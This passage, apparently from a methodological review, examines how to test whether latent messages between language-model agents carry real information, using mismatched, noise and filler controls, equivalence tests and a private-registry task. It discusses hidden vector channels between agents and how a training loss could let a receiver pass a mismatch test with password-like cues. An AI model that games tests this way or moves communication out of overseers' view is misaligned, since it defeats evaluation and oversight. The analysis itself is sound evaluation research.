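| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 43.63 |

Testing all four combinations makes the result much more convincing. If Jo and colleagues had compared only the first and last rows, the EEG-trained model might still have been using the recordings, while the noise-trained one reached the same score in some other way. The second row excludes this for BART, which did just as well when noise replaced the recordings it had trained on, so it had evidently learned to ignore them.

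The high scores came from teacher forcing, in which the model gets the correct previous words before it predicts each new one. Language models are normally trained this way, but earlier researchers had also used teacher forcing in testing, where it gives away most of the sentence. When a test sentence contained "Tinseltown", models trained on EEG and on noise both produced "seltown" near the right place, presumably because they had just received "Tin". Teacher forcing multiplied BLEU-1 scores by 2.6 to 4.6. Without it, models often began with "He was" regardless of what the person had been reading. For a sentence about a mediocre film, the EEG model produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

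T5 may be a partial exception. Without teacher forcing, the EEG-trained T5 scored 1.2 BLEU-1 points higher on EEG than on noise, and 1.1 points higher in a second, overlapping set of recordings. The noise-trained T5 could not have learned what EEG means, so its results give some idea of how much of this difference is chance. It scored 0.4 points higher on EEG in one set and 0.4 points higher on noise in the other. The EEG-trained model's advantage is larger than that, but it is still far too small to count as reading thoughts, and Jo and colleagues give no error bars.

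The noise may also have retained a little information. The models receive one set of features for each word, and the noise is as long as the recording it replaces, so a model trained on noise could still learn to use the length of the sentence.

### Noise tests in 2026

Later EEG papers have adopted noise tests, but in different forms. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their SemKey system on real recordings and gave it Gaussian noise only at test time. SemKey produced gibberish from the noise, whereas an earlier system, GLIM, still wrote fluent sentences. Wang and colleagues conclude that SemKey depends strictly on the brain signal.

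The gibberish shows that SemKey's output depends on the kind of input it gets, but not that SemKey decodes the sentence, because a receiver that wasn't trained on noise may fail when given it, as the LatentMAS solvers did. The scores suggest that much of the drop occurred because the noise disrupted SemKey. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the correct sentence's content words that appeared in the output. SemKey recovered 2.71% from real EEG and 0.04% from noise. An older model that produced the same sentence for every input recovered 2.04%, slightly less than SemKey recovered from real EEG and far more than it recovered from noise.

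The better evidence for SemKey is a matching test, in which its output was closer to the correct sentence than to 23 others in 16.24% of trials, when chance is 4.17%. But SemKey also receives labels such as the participant and the dataset, and one of the two ZuCo datasets contains no film reviews, so the dataset label alone gives some information about the topic. Training a copy of SemKey on noise with the same labels would show how much of the 16.24% is possible without brain data.

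Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, trained models on noise as well as testing them on it. On ZuCo, they found no reliable difference between EEG and noise for any of eight models. They argue that the problem is the recordings, because EEG changes so much from day to day. They made a new dataset in which two participants silently recalled the same sentences up to 16 times. They scored models by the correlation between the vector each produced from the recording and a language model's vector for the sentence. On the new dataset, the eight models scored between 9.13% and 17.13% with EEG and between 1.44% and 6.51% with noise.

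That gap would be good evidence if the noise scores came from the new dataset, but that is doubtful. For all eight models, the published noise score is identical to its ZuCo noise score to two decimal places, and the paper doesn't explain why. Models trained separately on different sentences would be unlikely to match this closely. The new dataset needs its own noise baseline because a model can learn what a typical sentence vector looks like from the training text alone, and repeated sentences make this easier.

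Zhang and colleagues also compared the recordings directly, without a language model. When one participant imagined the same sentence on different days, the recordings had a similarity of 18.27% on one measure, compared with 17.70% for different sentences. They take this as a sign of weak but real linguistic information. Testing the trained models on recordings of a different sentence from the same participant and session would be useful, because replacing the recordings with noise removes the effects of the participant's state and the equipment as well as the sentence.

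### Gains that don't come from the message

An extra input can help a model learn without giving it useful information at test time. This problem arose in machine translation when researchers added pictures to the captions they were translating. For *Good for Misconceived Reasons* (2021), Wu, Kong and colleagues built two systems designed to show how much the pictures contributed. Both improved on text-only translation about as much as other recent systems had, yet they had learned to ignore the pictures. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

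Training on the substitute can separate this kind of gain from the use of information. Write A(a, b) for the score of a model trained with input a and tested with input b. Then

A(real, real) − A(none, none) = [A(real, real) − A(substitute, substitute)] + [A(substitute, substitute) − A(none, none)]

The first bracket measures the gain from using real pictures instead of irrelevant ones. The second measures the gain from adding any extra input, including the effects of regularisation and of the extra parameters the model needs to process that input. If regularisation explains the whole gain, the first bracket is zero.

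The first bracket can also be zero because the caption already contains everything the translator needs. Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) suspected this of the short, repetitive captions in the standard dataset. In *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, they removed part of the source text and found that models could then use the picture to translate better. This addresses the redundancy objection directly, since a new model can't recover information from text that has been removed.

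Latent messages may also help by giving the receiver extra positions at which to compute. In Interlat, the message follows the task description, so at each message position the model can attend to the task and store an intermediate result. It could do the same with a row of meaningless dots. Du and colleagues mention work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues that uses such filler tokens to support reasoning within one model. The corresponding control for Interlat would be a receiver trained with as many filler tokens as the message has vectors. If that receiver did as well as the one with real messages, extra computation would be enough to explain the gain.

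The receiver has to train with the fillers, because a model can't be expected to use a row of dots for anything without that training. The fillers also have to come after the question, because a transformer's tokens draw only on what comes before them. LatentMAS puts its cache before the question, and the solver doesn't recompute the cached positions anyway. A test of whether LatentMAS gains from extra computation would have to give the solver fillers after the question and match the other agents' computation.

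*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) raises the same doubt about a model that reasons by feeding its own vectors back to itself. The vectors may carry reasoning steps, or they may help mainly by giving the model extra positions for computation. Training a model with fillers in their place would distinguish these explanations.

### Training on the control itself

Training on a substitute can make a test fairer, but it can also spoil one. Interlat's receiver trains with an additional loss that rewards it for responding differently to matched and mismatched messages. At each output position t in the set S of positions used for training, the system computes the receiver's next-token probabilities with the matched message, P_t, and with a message from another task in the same batch, Q_t. It then adds to the loss a multiple of

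$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\text{JSD}(P_t,Q_t)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that Zhang and Emu use to measure how far a swap moves the receiver's predictions. The larger the difference, the lower the loss.

Du and colleagues added this term because it may otherwise be easier for a receiver to ignore the message. But their mismatched test also replaces the message with one from another task. Training has therefore prepared the receiver for the test, which it can pass either by getting better with the matched message or by getting worse with the mismatched one.

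Suppose the receiver gives the correct next token a probability of 0.7 whichever message it gets, and gives the rest to one wrong token. The divergence is zero. If training lowers the correct token's probability to 0.1 when the message is mismatched, the divergence rises to about 0.21 and the loss improves. The matched message is no more useful than before, but the measured pairing effect rises from zero to 60 percentage points. The ordinary task loss doesn't prevent this, because it is computed only on responses to matched messages. Interlat has another term that keeps predictions close to those the model makes from a written plan, but it also applies only to matched messages.

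To exploit this, the receiver must detect whether a message belongs to its task, which takes very little information. The message could work like a password that identifies the task but contains no information about how to do it. A receiver that performed normally with a matching password and badly with any other would show a large pairing effect without using the sender's plan.

Interlat probably isn't as bad as that. Its receivers did about as well with messages from other tasks as with no messages. But with those messages they scored 0.8 to 6.9 points lower than the models trained without messages, in all six columns of the results. The separation loss could have caused this, but so could ordinary reliance on messages.

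Du and colleagues also trained a 7B receiver without the separation loss. Its success rate on seen tasks with matched messages was 58.81%, compared with 70.48% for the full system. They say it had learned to ignore the messages, but they don't report its success rate with mismatched ones. That test would show whether it ignored them, and since this receiver was trained without the separation loss, the loss couldn't have influenced the result.

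They also cite a sudden fall in the separation loss after about 2,200 training steps as the moment when the receiver began to exploit the sender's information. The fall shows that the receiver had learned to distinguish matched from mismatched messages, as the loss required. (The published curve starts near ln 2, although the formula gives 0 for identical predictions. The code may add a constant, which would not affect training.)

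*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, from October 2026, uses a similar loss term to train its smaller model, Tiny-A2D. The term has a weight of 0.2 and applies to a quarter of each batch of 64 over 960 steps, so the channel trains on about 15,000 swaps. The risk is smaller than in Interlat because the receiver can't do this task alone. A password wouldn't help it, and its high accuracy with matched messages shows that the fact gets across. The training may still have affected how badly the receiver does with the wrong message. The paper's larger model, Dream-7B, learns its channel without such a term, so its mismatched test doesn't have this problem.

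Restoring an independent test requires a substitute that was not used in training. Zeros and noise qualify, but they bring back the problem of unfamiliar input. The receiver's own message is a better choice. The *Hidden Messages* experiments include this control, which passes the receiver's own state through the same channel. The result has the form of a real message and belongs to the right example, so a receiver that only checked for a matching message would probably accept it, but it contains nothing from the sender.

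For Interlat, the most informative substitute would be a different plan for the same task. If the task is to find a mug, the experimenter could produce one message from a plan that starts with the cabinets and another from a plan that starts with the drawers. A receiver that only checks whether a message belongs to the task would accept either one, and the separation loss never contrasted two such messages. A receiver that uses the plan should open the cabinets first when given one message and the drawers first when given the other.

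## When a substitute changes nothing: an empty channel or an unneeded one

Sometimes replacing a message makes no difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for example, did equally well on GSM8K with matched and mismatched LatentMAS caches. In such cases, the channel may carry nothing about the question that the receiver can use. Or it may carry something useful that the receiver doesn't need, because it has the question in its own prompt and can solve the problem alone. The message may also help, but too little for the experiment to detect.

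If a substitute changes nothing because the channel is empty, the channel needs repair. A channel that this task doesn't need might still be valuable on another, and an experiment too weak to detect a difference needs more data.

Cheng and colleagues tried to tell an empty channel from an unneeded one in two ways. They repeated the swap on a task that the receiver can't do without the message, to check that the channel can deliver information and that the test can detect it. On the ordinary benchmarks, they ran equivalence tests, which can establish that an effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The two kinds of task differ in receiver need, which is how much the receiver depends on information that only the sender has.

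### A registry that only the sender sees

In the special task, the sender reads a registry of four lines such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver gets only a question that names one of the signal words and asks which of four entities, labelled A to D, keeps it. A program makes up the words at test time, so the receiver can't have learned the pairings in training and can only guess without the message.

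Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and three random seeds in each condition. Besides matched, mismatched and zeroed caches, they ran two conditions that are possible only when the sender has private information. In one, the sender reads an irrelevant registry, which has the same format but can't be used to answer the question. In the other, the receiver gets the real registry as text, to check that the receiver can do the task. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

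| Receiver | Matched | Mismatched | Irrelevant registry | Zeroed | Registry as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 8.9 | 22.7 | 3.7 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 13.7 | 22.7 | 9.3 | 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0 | 99.9 |
| phi-4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 0 | 100 |

With matched caches, the 8B model got all 1,500 answers right. With caches from a sender that had read an irrelevant registry, it scored between 23.4% and 25.2% in each run, about what guessing would give.

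Mismatched caches gave 11.1%, well below guessing. In nearly two-thirds of cases the receiver gave the correct answer to the donor's question, so it was apparently reading the wrong registry. The pairing effect of 89 points therefore includes the harm from a misleading message. The 76-point difference from the irrelevant registry is a better measure of what the right message contributes.

A list of paired words is easy to look up, so Cheng and colleagues also put the pairings into short paragraphs, with sentences that begin "During the survey" or "Meanwhile". The 8B model again got every answer right with matched caches, and it scored below 7% in every control condition. With mismatched caches, nearly all its outputs were readable but wrong. With irrelevant caches, only about 20% were readable, and about a quarter of those were right.

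So the LatentMAS channel isn't empty, and the code that swaps the caches works. Without a check like this, a reader could mistake a broken channel for an unneeded one. For example, a single latent step per agent made Llama-3.2-3B's output incoherent. Cheng and colleagues exclude that model from the audit, which seems right, because swapping two unusable caches would also have made no difference.

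### Showing that an effect is small

On the ordinary benchmarks, most of the differences between matched and mismatched caches were close to zero. A conventional significance test can't provide evidence that the effect is small, because it measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Unsurprising data may mean that the effect is absent or that the experiment was poor.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and tries to reject it. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Cheng and colleagues set the margin at 2.8 percentage points. For the 8B model on MedQA, the calculation goes like this:

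1. Subtract the mismatched score from the matched score in each of the five runs. The differences are +1.2, −2.0, +2.4, −1.0 and +1.4 points.
2. Take their mean, 0.40, and their standard deviation, 1.83. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.817.
3. Measure how far the mean lies from each end of the margin, in standard errors:

$$t_{\text{upper}}=\frac{2.8-0.40}{0.817}=2.94,\qquad t_{\text{lower}}=\frac{0.40+2.8}{0.817}=3.92$$

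4. Convert these to probabilities, using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the true effect were +2.8, a mean this far below it would occur about 2.1% of the time. If it were −2.8, a mean this far above it would occur about 0.9% of the time.
5. Report the larger probability. Since .021 is below .05, the test rejects effects of 2.8 points or more in either direction.

One can reach the same verdict from the 90% confidence interval, which is 0.40 ± 2.13 × 0.817, or −1.34 to 2.14. It lies entirely between −2.8 and +2.8. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error.)

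Suppose Cheng and colleagues had stopped after the first two runs, with differences of +1.2 and −2.0. A conventional test would have found no significant difference, as it does with all five runs. But the 90% interval would have run from −10.5 to 9.7, and the equivalence test would have failed badly.

The table gives the results for all the benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Receiver and benchmark | Pairing effect | 90% interval | Equivalence within 2.8 points |
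|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | +1.52 | 1.08 to 1.96 | established |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | +0.20 | −1.19 to 1.59 | established |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.00 | −0.98 to 0.98 | established |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | −0.36 | −1.08 to 0.36 | established |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | +0.40 | −1.34 to 2.14 | established |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | −0.44 | −1.06 to 0.18 | established |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | −0.04 | −0.66 to 0.58 | established |
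| Mistral-Nemo-12B, GSM8K | −1.12 | −2.55 to 0.31 | not established |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, ARC-Challenge | −0.88 | −2.74 to 0.98 | not established |

The 4B model's result on GSM8K shows that an effect can be detectable but small. Matched caches did better in all five runs, by an average of about eight questions in 500 (1.6 points), but the equivalence test excludes an advantage of 2.8 points or more.

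Both of Nemo's intervals fit inside the margin, but neither result counts as equivalence. Cheng and colleagues applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run several tests together. With two benchmarks, the smaller p-value has to be below .025, and Nemo's smaller p-value was .033. This was largely due to one run, which had a difference of −3.8 points on GSM8K, while the other four had differences between −0.4 and −0.6.

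Cheng and colleagues call the tests pre-registered, meaning that they wrote the margin and the rules in a dated document released with the code, rather than filing them with an outside registry. They had already run three-seed versions of the 4B and 8B experiments. They say those runs influenced no choices, but they don't report the results.

### Where the margin comes from

Almost any two conditions would count as equivalent if the margin were wide enough, so the choice of 2.8 points matters. Cheng and colleagues took it from LatentMAS. Zou and colleagues, who designed that system, report that their four-agent chain scores an average of 2.8% better than an equivalent chain that exchanges text. Cheng and colleagues reason that if the pairing effect is smaller than that, content about the particular question contributes less than the gain the designers claim.

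The gain over text and the pairing effect measure different things, however. A latent channel that conveyed exactly what a text channel does would have no gain over text, but its pairing effect could be large. A single model is the more natural comparison, and LatentMAS beat it by 12.7 points on GSM8K and 22.3 on MedQA at the 8B size. If the planner's content about each question explained most of those gains, the pairing effects would be far above 2.8 points, which the equivalence tests rule out.

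However, 2.8 points probably overstates the gain over text. In the Qwen3 results tables for the chain, the average gain is about 1.5 percentage points, or about 2.3% of the text system's score. The published 2.8% therefore looks more like a relative improvement than a difference in points.

Cheng and colleagues considered basing each benchmark's margin on its reported gain, but for the models and benchmarks they tested, the reported gains over text range from −1.6 to +2.3 points, and a negative margin makes no sense. They instead report how many of the seven Qwen3 results would pass at narrower margins, without correcting for multiple tests: six at 2 points, four at 1.5, two at 1 and none at 0.5. These results therefore provide no evidence of equivalence to within half a point, or two or three questions in 500.

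The tests also leave out the two programming benchmarks on which LatentMAS reported its largest gains over text. The gains were 5.1 points on MBPP+ with the 8B model and 5.4 points on HumanEval+ with the 14B model. MBPP+ has 378 problems and HumanEval+ has 164, too few for a design that needs 500. The competition maths benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

On ARC-Challenge, the 8B model got 96.6% right with no message, so even a perfect message could have added only 3.4 points. The pairing effect could have been larger than that only if mismatched caches lowered accuracy below the no-message score. MedQA is a much better test, because the same model scored 64.2% without a message.

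### Runs or questions as the unit

Cheng and colleagues treat each MedQA run as a single observation, so their calculation used only five numbers, although the experiment produced 5,000 answers. All five runs had the same questions, caches and donor assignment, and the seed changed only the receiver's random choice of words. The interval therefore indicates how much the result would vary if the same receiver answered the same questions again. It doesn't account for variation from the choice of questions.

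They justify using runs by arguing that answers within a run aren't independent repetitions of the receiver's sampling. As evidence that runs differ, they note that the pairing effect changed sign between runs in seven of the nine rows above. But independent answers would also produce sign changes. If the receiver had an independent 75% chance of answering each MedQA question correctly in either condition, the difference between two scores out of 500 would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The observed standard deviation was 1.8, so this comparison gives no evidence that answers within a run are correlated.

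Treating each run as one observation is usually cautious, since five observations give a fairly wide interval. But for the 4B model on GSM8K, the five differences were close together, and the 95% interval is only about 0.95 to 2.09. Cheng and colleagues also estimated the variation with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples both runs and questions from the existing data. For this model, it gives a much wider interval, 0.32 to 2.72.

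Even the bootstrap may understate the uncertainty about new questions, because it draws a separate set of questions for each run, as if the five runs had used different ones. Drawing the questions once and keeping all five results for each would better estimate how the result would change with other questions. Cheng and colleagues rely instead on similar results across benchmarks and models. For the repeat of the experiment with the 8B model on the official GSM8K test set, the calculation used for MedQA gives a 90% interval of −1.73 to 0.45, again within the margin.

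Zhang and Emu treat the question as the unit of analysis, so their intervals account for the choice of questions. They also chose a narrower margin of 1 point. But they had only 40 to 100 questions for each model and benchmark, and none of the intervals they show lies within the margin. With 60 questions and one run, one extra correct answer raises the score by 1.67 points. Their near-zero results therefore can't establish that a message's effect is negligible.

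A margin of 1 point is hard to meet. Suppose that matched and mismatched messages lead to different outcomes on 9% of questions, with as many gains as losses. The difference for a single question, counted as +1, 0 or −1, then has a standard deviation of 0.3. For a 90% interval of ±0.01, the experimenter needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 2{,}400$$

questions, and more than that to pass the test reliably. The GSM8K test set has 1,319.

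### The registry test on C2C and KVComm

The registry task can also expose a channel that fails to deliver the sender's message. Cheng and colleagues used it on two more systems, again with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. KVComm passes on only some layers of the sender's cache, here 11 of 36. C2C (cache-to-cache) uses a trained projector to convert the cache of a different model, here Qwen2.5-7B, for the receiver.

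| Channel | Matched | Mismatched | Irrelevant registry | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% |
| C2C | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% |

KVComm's pairing effect was 10.8, 7.2 and 9.0 points in the three runs, so some information about the registry got through. The effect is only about a tenth of LatentMAS's, even though Cheng and colleagues had chosen the layers using 100 examples of the same task, which should have favoured KVComm. KVComm's other three conditions all scored near chance, so nearly all of the benefit that the test detected came from having the right message.

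With C2C, the pairing effect was +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points. The receiver couldn't have solved the task alone, so these results can't be explained by it not needing the message. The method used for MedQA gives a 90% interval of about −3.0 to 3.5 points, so the experiment would probably have detected an effect even a twentieth the size of LatentMAS's. Cheng and colleagues claim only that they detected no transfer specific to the example.

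This is the closest the audit comes to finding an empty channel, but the channel may be empty only in this use. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that C2C assumes both models process the same input, and in the registry task they don't. C2C's published results also come mainly from a much smaller receiver, with 0.6 billion parameters, and include the pair tested here only as one point on a graph. The projector may pass on something useful when both models have the question, but fail to pass on facts that the receiver has never seen.

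Because C2C's projector learned from natural language, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the odd format explained the result. When they put the pairings into short paragraphs, the differences were −0.2, −0.2 and +2.6 points. This test is weaker because only about half of the outputs were readable.

For C2C, comparing matched caches only with zeroed ones would have been misleading. Matched caches beat zeroed caches by 17 points on the registry task, but so did caches about the wrong registry, so the gain is not evidence of communication.

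### Giving the receiver the registry as text

The contrast between the registry task and the benchmarks suggests that matching matters only when the receiver needs the message. But the two differ in other ways. The registry task involves looking up invented words, while the benchmarks involve solving problems. The registry tests also swapped the cache at the end of a four-agent chain, whereas the benchmark tests had one sender and one receiver.

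Cheng and colleagues therefore varied how much the receiver needed the cache in the registry task by putting the registry into the receiver's prompt as text. Without the text, the 8B model had a pairing effect of 88.0 to 89.4 points in the three runs. With it, the receiver got 500 out of 500 in every run, whether its cache was matched, mismatched or made from an irrelevant registry, so the pairing effect was zero.

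They acknowledge that this supports their explanation but doesn't establish it. A receiver that already gets everything right can't improve, so the matched cache would have shown no benefit however useful it was. Mismatched caches could still have lowered the score here, since they had led the receiver to the donor's answer in nearly two-thirds of cases. They didn't, so the receiver evidently used the registry in its own prompt rather than the conflicting one in the cache.

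Supplying only part of the registry would avoid the ceiling. Suppose the receiver reads two of the four pairings as text. Half the time, the question is about one of those two and the receiver knows the answer. Otherwise, it can eliminate two entities and guess between the other two, so a perfect reasoner would score 75% without a message. With one pairing as text it would score 50%, and with none 25%. An experimenter could then check whether the benefit of a matched cache shrinks from 75 points to 50 and then 25 as the receiver's need for the message falls, with the task and prompt format held nearly constant.

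In some real systems, the sender has private information. Cheng and colleagues mention one for diagnosing rare diseases, in which hospitals keep their patient records and exchange compact KV caches. A near-zero pairing effect there would be much more worrying than one on GSM8K.

### What the LatentMAS designers can say in reply

All of this is consistent with the theorem of Zou and colleagues, which guarantees only that the cache reaches the receiver without loss. If anything, the registry results support the theorem, because the Qwen3 models did about as well with the cache as with text. Nemo did worse with the cache, but this isn't a counterexample, because the theorem compares identical inputs and the text condition put the registry in a different place in the prompt.

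Their ablation, in which accuracy fell when agents passed on truncated text, is also consistent with the audit. Cheng and colleagues note that the ordinary text-based system beat the truncated version on every task reported, so the use of text alone can't explain the drop. The truncation may well have caused much of it.

A better defence is that the benchmarks don't test the channel fairly. Chen and colleagues made a version of this criticism in June 2026, two months before Cheng and colleagues' audit. They say that most evaluations of latent communication are "context-aware": the receiver keeps the original question. The message then only has to guide the receiver's reasoning about information it already has, and even a partial or damaged message may be enough. They propose also testing channels in a "context-unaware" setting, where the receiver must answer from the sender's cache alone.

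To compare the two settings, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver. They kept random subsets of the attention heads in the sender's cache, recorded the accuracy each time, and estimated every head's contribution with a regression that pushes small contributions to zero. Then they removed the parts of the cache that seemed least important. The receiver performed well with a small part of the cache when it had the question, but needed a much larger part when it didn't. They conclude that the reasoning signal in a cache is sparse and the knowledge is dense.

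Cheng and colleagues' results suggest another explanation for why a sparse part of the cache can be enough, since a receiver that can solve the problem alone will also do well with very little of the cache. Chen and colleagues found that their ranking identified important parts better than random removal did, so some parts matter more than others. But those parts might supply something generic, such as help with the answer format. Replacing them with the same parts of another question's cache would test this.

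In GSM8K, the receiver normally sees the question and doesn't need the sender's message. If the question were hidden, the receiver would need the message, and a matched cache would almost certainly beat a mismatched one because only the matched cache contains the right question. Like the registry task, this would test whether a channel can deliver what the sender has read, but not Zou and colleagues' claim that it also delivers "latent thoughts", the product of the sender's reasoning.

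On ordinary benchmarks, the sender could add only reasoning about a particular question. A near-zero pairing effect could mean that the planner reasoned well but the solver didn't need the help, or that the planner's latent steps contained no useful reasoning. The registry results can't be used to tell which, because a channel can deliver a fact from the sender's prompt without delivering any reasoning. Tests on harder problems might distinguish the two explanations. Zhang and Emu found an encouraging positive pairing effect for the 4B model on MATH-500, but only in a single small run.

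Another way would be to limit the solver to a final answer with no written working. It would then have little opportunity to reason about the question, so the planner's work would be much more useful. The experimenter would compare matched caches with mismatched ones and with matched caches that contain the planner's prompt but no latent steps. If all three gave the same accuracy even though the solver often answered incorrectly, the latent steps would probably contain little that the solver could use.

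## When a substitute lowers accuracy: lost information, damage or misdirection

On the registry task, where only the sender reads the facts, a mismatched cache lowered the Qwen3-8B receiver's accuracy by 89 points. A drop like this can have three causes. The receiver may lack information that the matched message supplied, the substitute may disrupt the receiver's computation, or the receiver may read the substitute correctly and use information that is wrong for its question.

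Each cause affects the outputs differently. A receiver that merely lacks information gives valid answers that are right about as often as guesses. A disrupted receiver often produces text that the scoring program can't parse, and a misdirected one gives the answer that was right for the donor.

### Three controls with almost the same score

These differences may not show up in accuracy at all. When Cheng and colleagues put the registry into short paragraphs, their three control conditions scored within about a percentage point of each other. The percentages below combine three runs of 500 questions.

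| Cache | Correct | Readable | Correct among readable | Reached the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mismatched | 5.9 | 98.3 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant registry | 4.9 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Zeroed | 5.7 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 75.7 |

The mismatched row suggests misdirection, because the readable answers were right far less often than guesses would be. With a zeroed cache, three-quarters of the outputs were unreadable. In every run, the readable share and the share that reached the length limit add up to exactly 100%, so the receiver apparently either answered or kept writing until the program cut it off. The answers it gave with the zeroed cache were about as accurate as guesses. Zeroing therefore caused both damage and lost information. If every output had been readable and equally accurate, the score would have been about 24%.

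The irrelevant registry is harder to interpret. It left even fewer outputs readable than the zeros did, but only a quarter reached the limit, so more than half of all outputs ended normally without a readable answer. In these, the receiver may have written that none of the options matched what it had read, which would be a sensible response to missing information rather than a sign of damage. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show whether this happened.

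Matched messages can also do damage. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model drafted answers to 200 questions and a 4-billion-parameter critic decided whether to keep or replace each one. The critic's changes raised the number of correct answers by 1. When the critic's prompt was preceded by 16 vectors encoding a hidden signal from the drafting model, the number fell by 36. Shuffled vectors and the vectors of random words each lowered it by 46.

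With the vectors inserted, the critic gave no readable decision in 38 to 52 of 200 outputs (19% to 26%). These outputs all count as wrong, so they could account for nearly the whole loss in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the insertion itself caused the damage, regardless of what the vectors contained.

### Messages between diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a block of masked tokens and fills it in over many passes, so two models can exchange messages while both answers are unfinished. Alan-Barsag Gazzaev and colleagues test this in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*.

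Each agent has a private text and its own block of tokens. At an exchange, a small trained encoder compresses the sender's hidden state into four vectors of 128 numbers each. In the larger model, Dream-7B, a trained projector turns these into four extra input vectors at the front of the receiver's next pass. In the smaller model, Tiny-A2D, the receiver adds the decoded message to its own hidden state. The language models stay frozen, and only one designated agent's answer counts.

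The experiments use three tasks:

- In HM-Synth, the agents have to follow a chain of two to four lookup facts, some of which only the sender has. Tiny-A2D does this task.
- In a table-lookup task for Dream-7B, one agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and the other has the table of codes. The request has to go out and the code has to come back.
- QASC consists of science questions with eight options, each of which requires two facts. Both Dream-7B agents see the question, but each has only one of the facts, along with four distractors.

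If harm is defined as A(none) − A(mismatched), the generic effect with its sign reversed, then the pairing effect is the gain over silence plus the harm. This split shows how much of each pairing effect reflects an improvement.

| Task | No message | Mismatched | Matched | Gain over silence | Harm | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM-Synth | 8.6% | 9.3% | 72.9% | 64.3 | −0.7 | 63.6 |
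| Table lookup | 9.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 90.2 | 9.8 | 100.0 |
| QASC | 72.6% | 46.8% | 80.8% | 8.2 | 25.8 | 34.0 |

On QASC's 1,000 questions, the receiver got 726 right alone, 808 with matched messages and 468 with mismatched ones. Gazzaev and colleagues describe the 34-point difference between matched and mismatched messages as a content effect, and it is good evidence that the receiver responds to the message's content. But adding the channel raises accuracy by only 8.2 points over the receiver alone. The other 25.8 points are the drop in accuracy from giving the receiver the wrong message, which wouldn't happen in normal use unless something had gone wrong.

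Lost information can't explain why accuracy falls below that of a receiver given no message, because that receiver also lacks the sender's fact. The drop on QASC must therefore come from damage or misdirection. Misdirection is likely because Gazzaev and colleagues first trained the QASC encoder so that a classifier could recover the answer's label from the message. A message from another question whose answer is F may therefore steer the receiver toward option F on its own question, regardless of what that option says.

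These QASC scores come from a schedule with four exchanges. A single exchange just before the final decision scored higher, at 87.8%. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that early exchanges interfere while each agent is still working out what its fact implies. If so, even matched messages may misdirect a receiver when they carry the sender's provisional conclusions. On the table-lookup task, one late exchange scored only 10.8%, because the agent with the table can't choose a code until it learns which slot to look up. The paper gives no mismatched score for the late schedule, so that schedule's 15.2-point gain over silence on QASC can't be divided in the same way.

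### How much of a pairing effect is harm

The share varies greatly, even within one system. In *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), the sender drafts an answer and then passes on the keys and values it computed while drafting. Small trained projections convert these for a different receiver model. The experiments covered seven pairs of models. In some experiments both models saw the same question, and in others each model had only part of the evidence. The table gives average effects in percentage points.

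| Setting | Gain over silence | Harm | Pairing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question (35 combinations) | 24.24 | 1.41 | 25.65 |
| Divided evidence (14 combinations) | 2.51 | 10.98 | 13.49 |

When both models saw the question, harm made up about 5% of the pairing effect. With divided evidence it made up 81%, slightly more than on QASC.

The training may explain some of this contrast. It includes a penalty when a mismatched message makes the right answer noticeably less likely than silence does. This discourages harm from mismatched messages, whereas Interlat's separation loss can encourage it. But the penalty applied only to science questions that both models could see, so the receiver may not have learned to resist misleading evidence about anything else.

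A pairing effect can be positive even when the channel makes the receiver worse. With a 0.6-billion-parameter sender and divided evidence from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, Draft-KV's receiver got 32.28% right alone, 21.91% with matched messages and 14.47% with mismatched ones. The pairing effect is +7.44 points, but a user would get better accuracy by switching the channel off. Zhang and Emu also found a positive pairing effect but a small loss against silence for the 4B model on GSM8K.

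The opposite error is also possible, because a mismatched message can both help the receiver in some generic way and misdirect it. These effects partly cancel, so finding no harm doesn't prove that neither occurred.

### How the choice of donors sets the floor

The score of a misdirected receiver depends on how often the donor's answer happens to be right for the target as well. Let f be the share of outputs that follow the donor, c the share of examples whose donor has the same answer, and a the receiver's accuracy when it doesn't follow. If following is equally common whether or not the answers agree, then

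$$A(\text{mismatched})=f\,c+(1-f)\,a$$

Consider a question with four equally common answers and a receiver that can only guess without a message, so that a is 25%.

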